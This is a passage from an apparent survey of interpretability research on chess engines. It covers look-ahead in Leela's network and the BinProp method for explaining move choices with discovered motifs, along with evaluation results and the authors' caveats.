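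*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the Leela experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same squares. Information about the seventh move was weak but detectable. The attention head that was important in the original study had its largest effect when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square, and a smaller effect in the other three-move puzzles.

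Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. The altered positions had to be compatible with both lines. Replacing the activations at the square where one line's third move lands often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network considers both continuations. Cruz cautions, however, that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching and may miss information spread over several components.

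Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela preferred the correct move but the final output did not. To read a layer's preference, they skipped the remaining layers and sent its activations straight to the part of the network that chooses moves. When they repeated the patching experiments on these puzzles, the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.

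About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. When they adjusted the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the same adjustment the network also solved 34.4% of a separate group of puzzles that no layer had solved. The adjustment may therefore improve tactical play in general as well as undo the late change of preference.

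### Explaining a choice between two moves

We can also compare the positions that follow two different moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) does this with a method called BinProp. Its explanations consist of motifs, properties that a position either has or lacks, such as a safe passed pawn or an exposed enemy king. A motif can involve several pieces at once, so it can express joint conditions that separate scores for the pieces can't, such as "White has both bishops and Black does not."

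Language models can write fluent chess explanations, but these can be unreliable. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* altered 25 puzzles by shifting a king or pawn. The wording of the explanations usually changed with the position, but the researchers could seldom recover the model's chosen move from its explanation.

Press and Golubev test motifs on positions that Stockfish generates from a common starting point. Positive positions follow the best move and keep a modest advantage, while negative positions follow a weaker move that loses the advantage. A motif should be present only in the positive positions. All the positions are quiet, meaning neither side is in check or has an obvious way to win material.

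This test alone would accept shallow explanations. In one example, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first and false after the second, but it doesn't explain White's advantage. The researchers therefore add nearby negatives, which follow the best move until a later turn, when the side with the advantage loses that advantage by playing a weaker move. A nearby negative and the positive it branches from differ only in the last move by each side. The black pawn is still on d6 in the nearby negatives, so the motif fails to distinguish them from the positives.

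The researchers give the language model four positives and four negatives, then test its motifs on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. The generalisation score is the lowest accuracy across the three test groups, so a motif that is true of every nearby negative scores 0.

To find better motifs, BinProp uses a language model to write short programs that check a board for some property. It runs each program on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference between these two percentages is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by selecting up to three motifs that fit the example positions.

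Press and Golubev compared this with asking the same language models for motifs directly. BinProp scored higher with all eight models in chess, by an average of 15.7 percentage points. The smallest gain, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was 4.2 points and could be due to chance. The largest was for Anthropic's Fable 5, whose results varied by game:

| Game | Fable 5, asked directly | Fable 5 with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
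| Chess | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Go | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Shogi | 26.9% | 32.7% |
| Draughts | 35.5% | 24.1% |

Part of the gain may come from extra information, because BinProp tests its motifs on 200,000 evaluated positions, while the direct method uses only the eight examples. It is also unclear which parts of the discovery process help. In shorter runs with the same token budget, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs without feedback.

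The scores are also hard to interpret without other evidence. A program that answered true or false at random for each board would score about 35% on average, which is higher than any of the eight models scored in chess. Real motifs can score lower because they often give the same answer for every board in a group and so fail the whole group. BinProp's score of 29.6% doesn't mean that its motifs are worse than guessing, since random answers explain nothing.

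In one study, 15 titled chess masters compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They picked BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). The interval includes 50%, so the study doesn't establish a preference for BinProp.

BinProp's share rose to 74.6% on the questions where the masters were unanimous, but this adds little evidence in its favor. If each master independently had a 60% chance of preferring BinProp on every question, BinProp's share of unanimous decisions would be 69% with two masters per question and 77% with three. The interval for the unanimous questions also includes 50%.

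Sets of ten motifs were also used to predict which of two continuations Stockfish would rate higher. Sets with higher generalisation scores gave correct predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This suggests the score measures something useful about chess positions.

Press and Golubev do not claim that BinProp recovers the engine's reasoning. Stockfish may choose a move because its search leads to positions that its network rates highly, without checking for the motif in the explanation. The explanation can also change with the alternative move. The best move may stand out for keeping material equal when compared with a move that loses a pawn, or for putting pressure on the enemy king when compared with a passive move.
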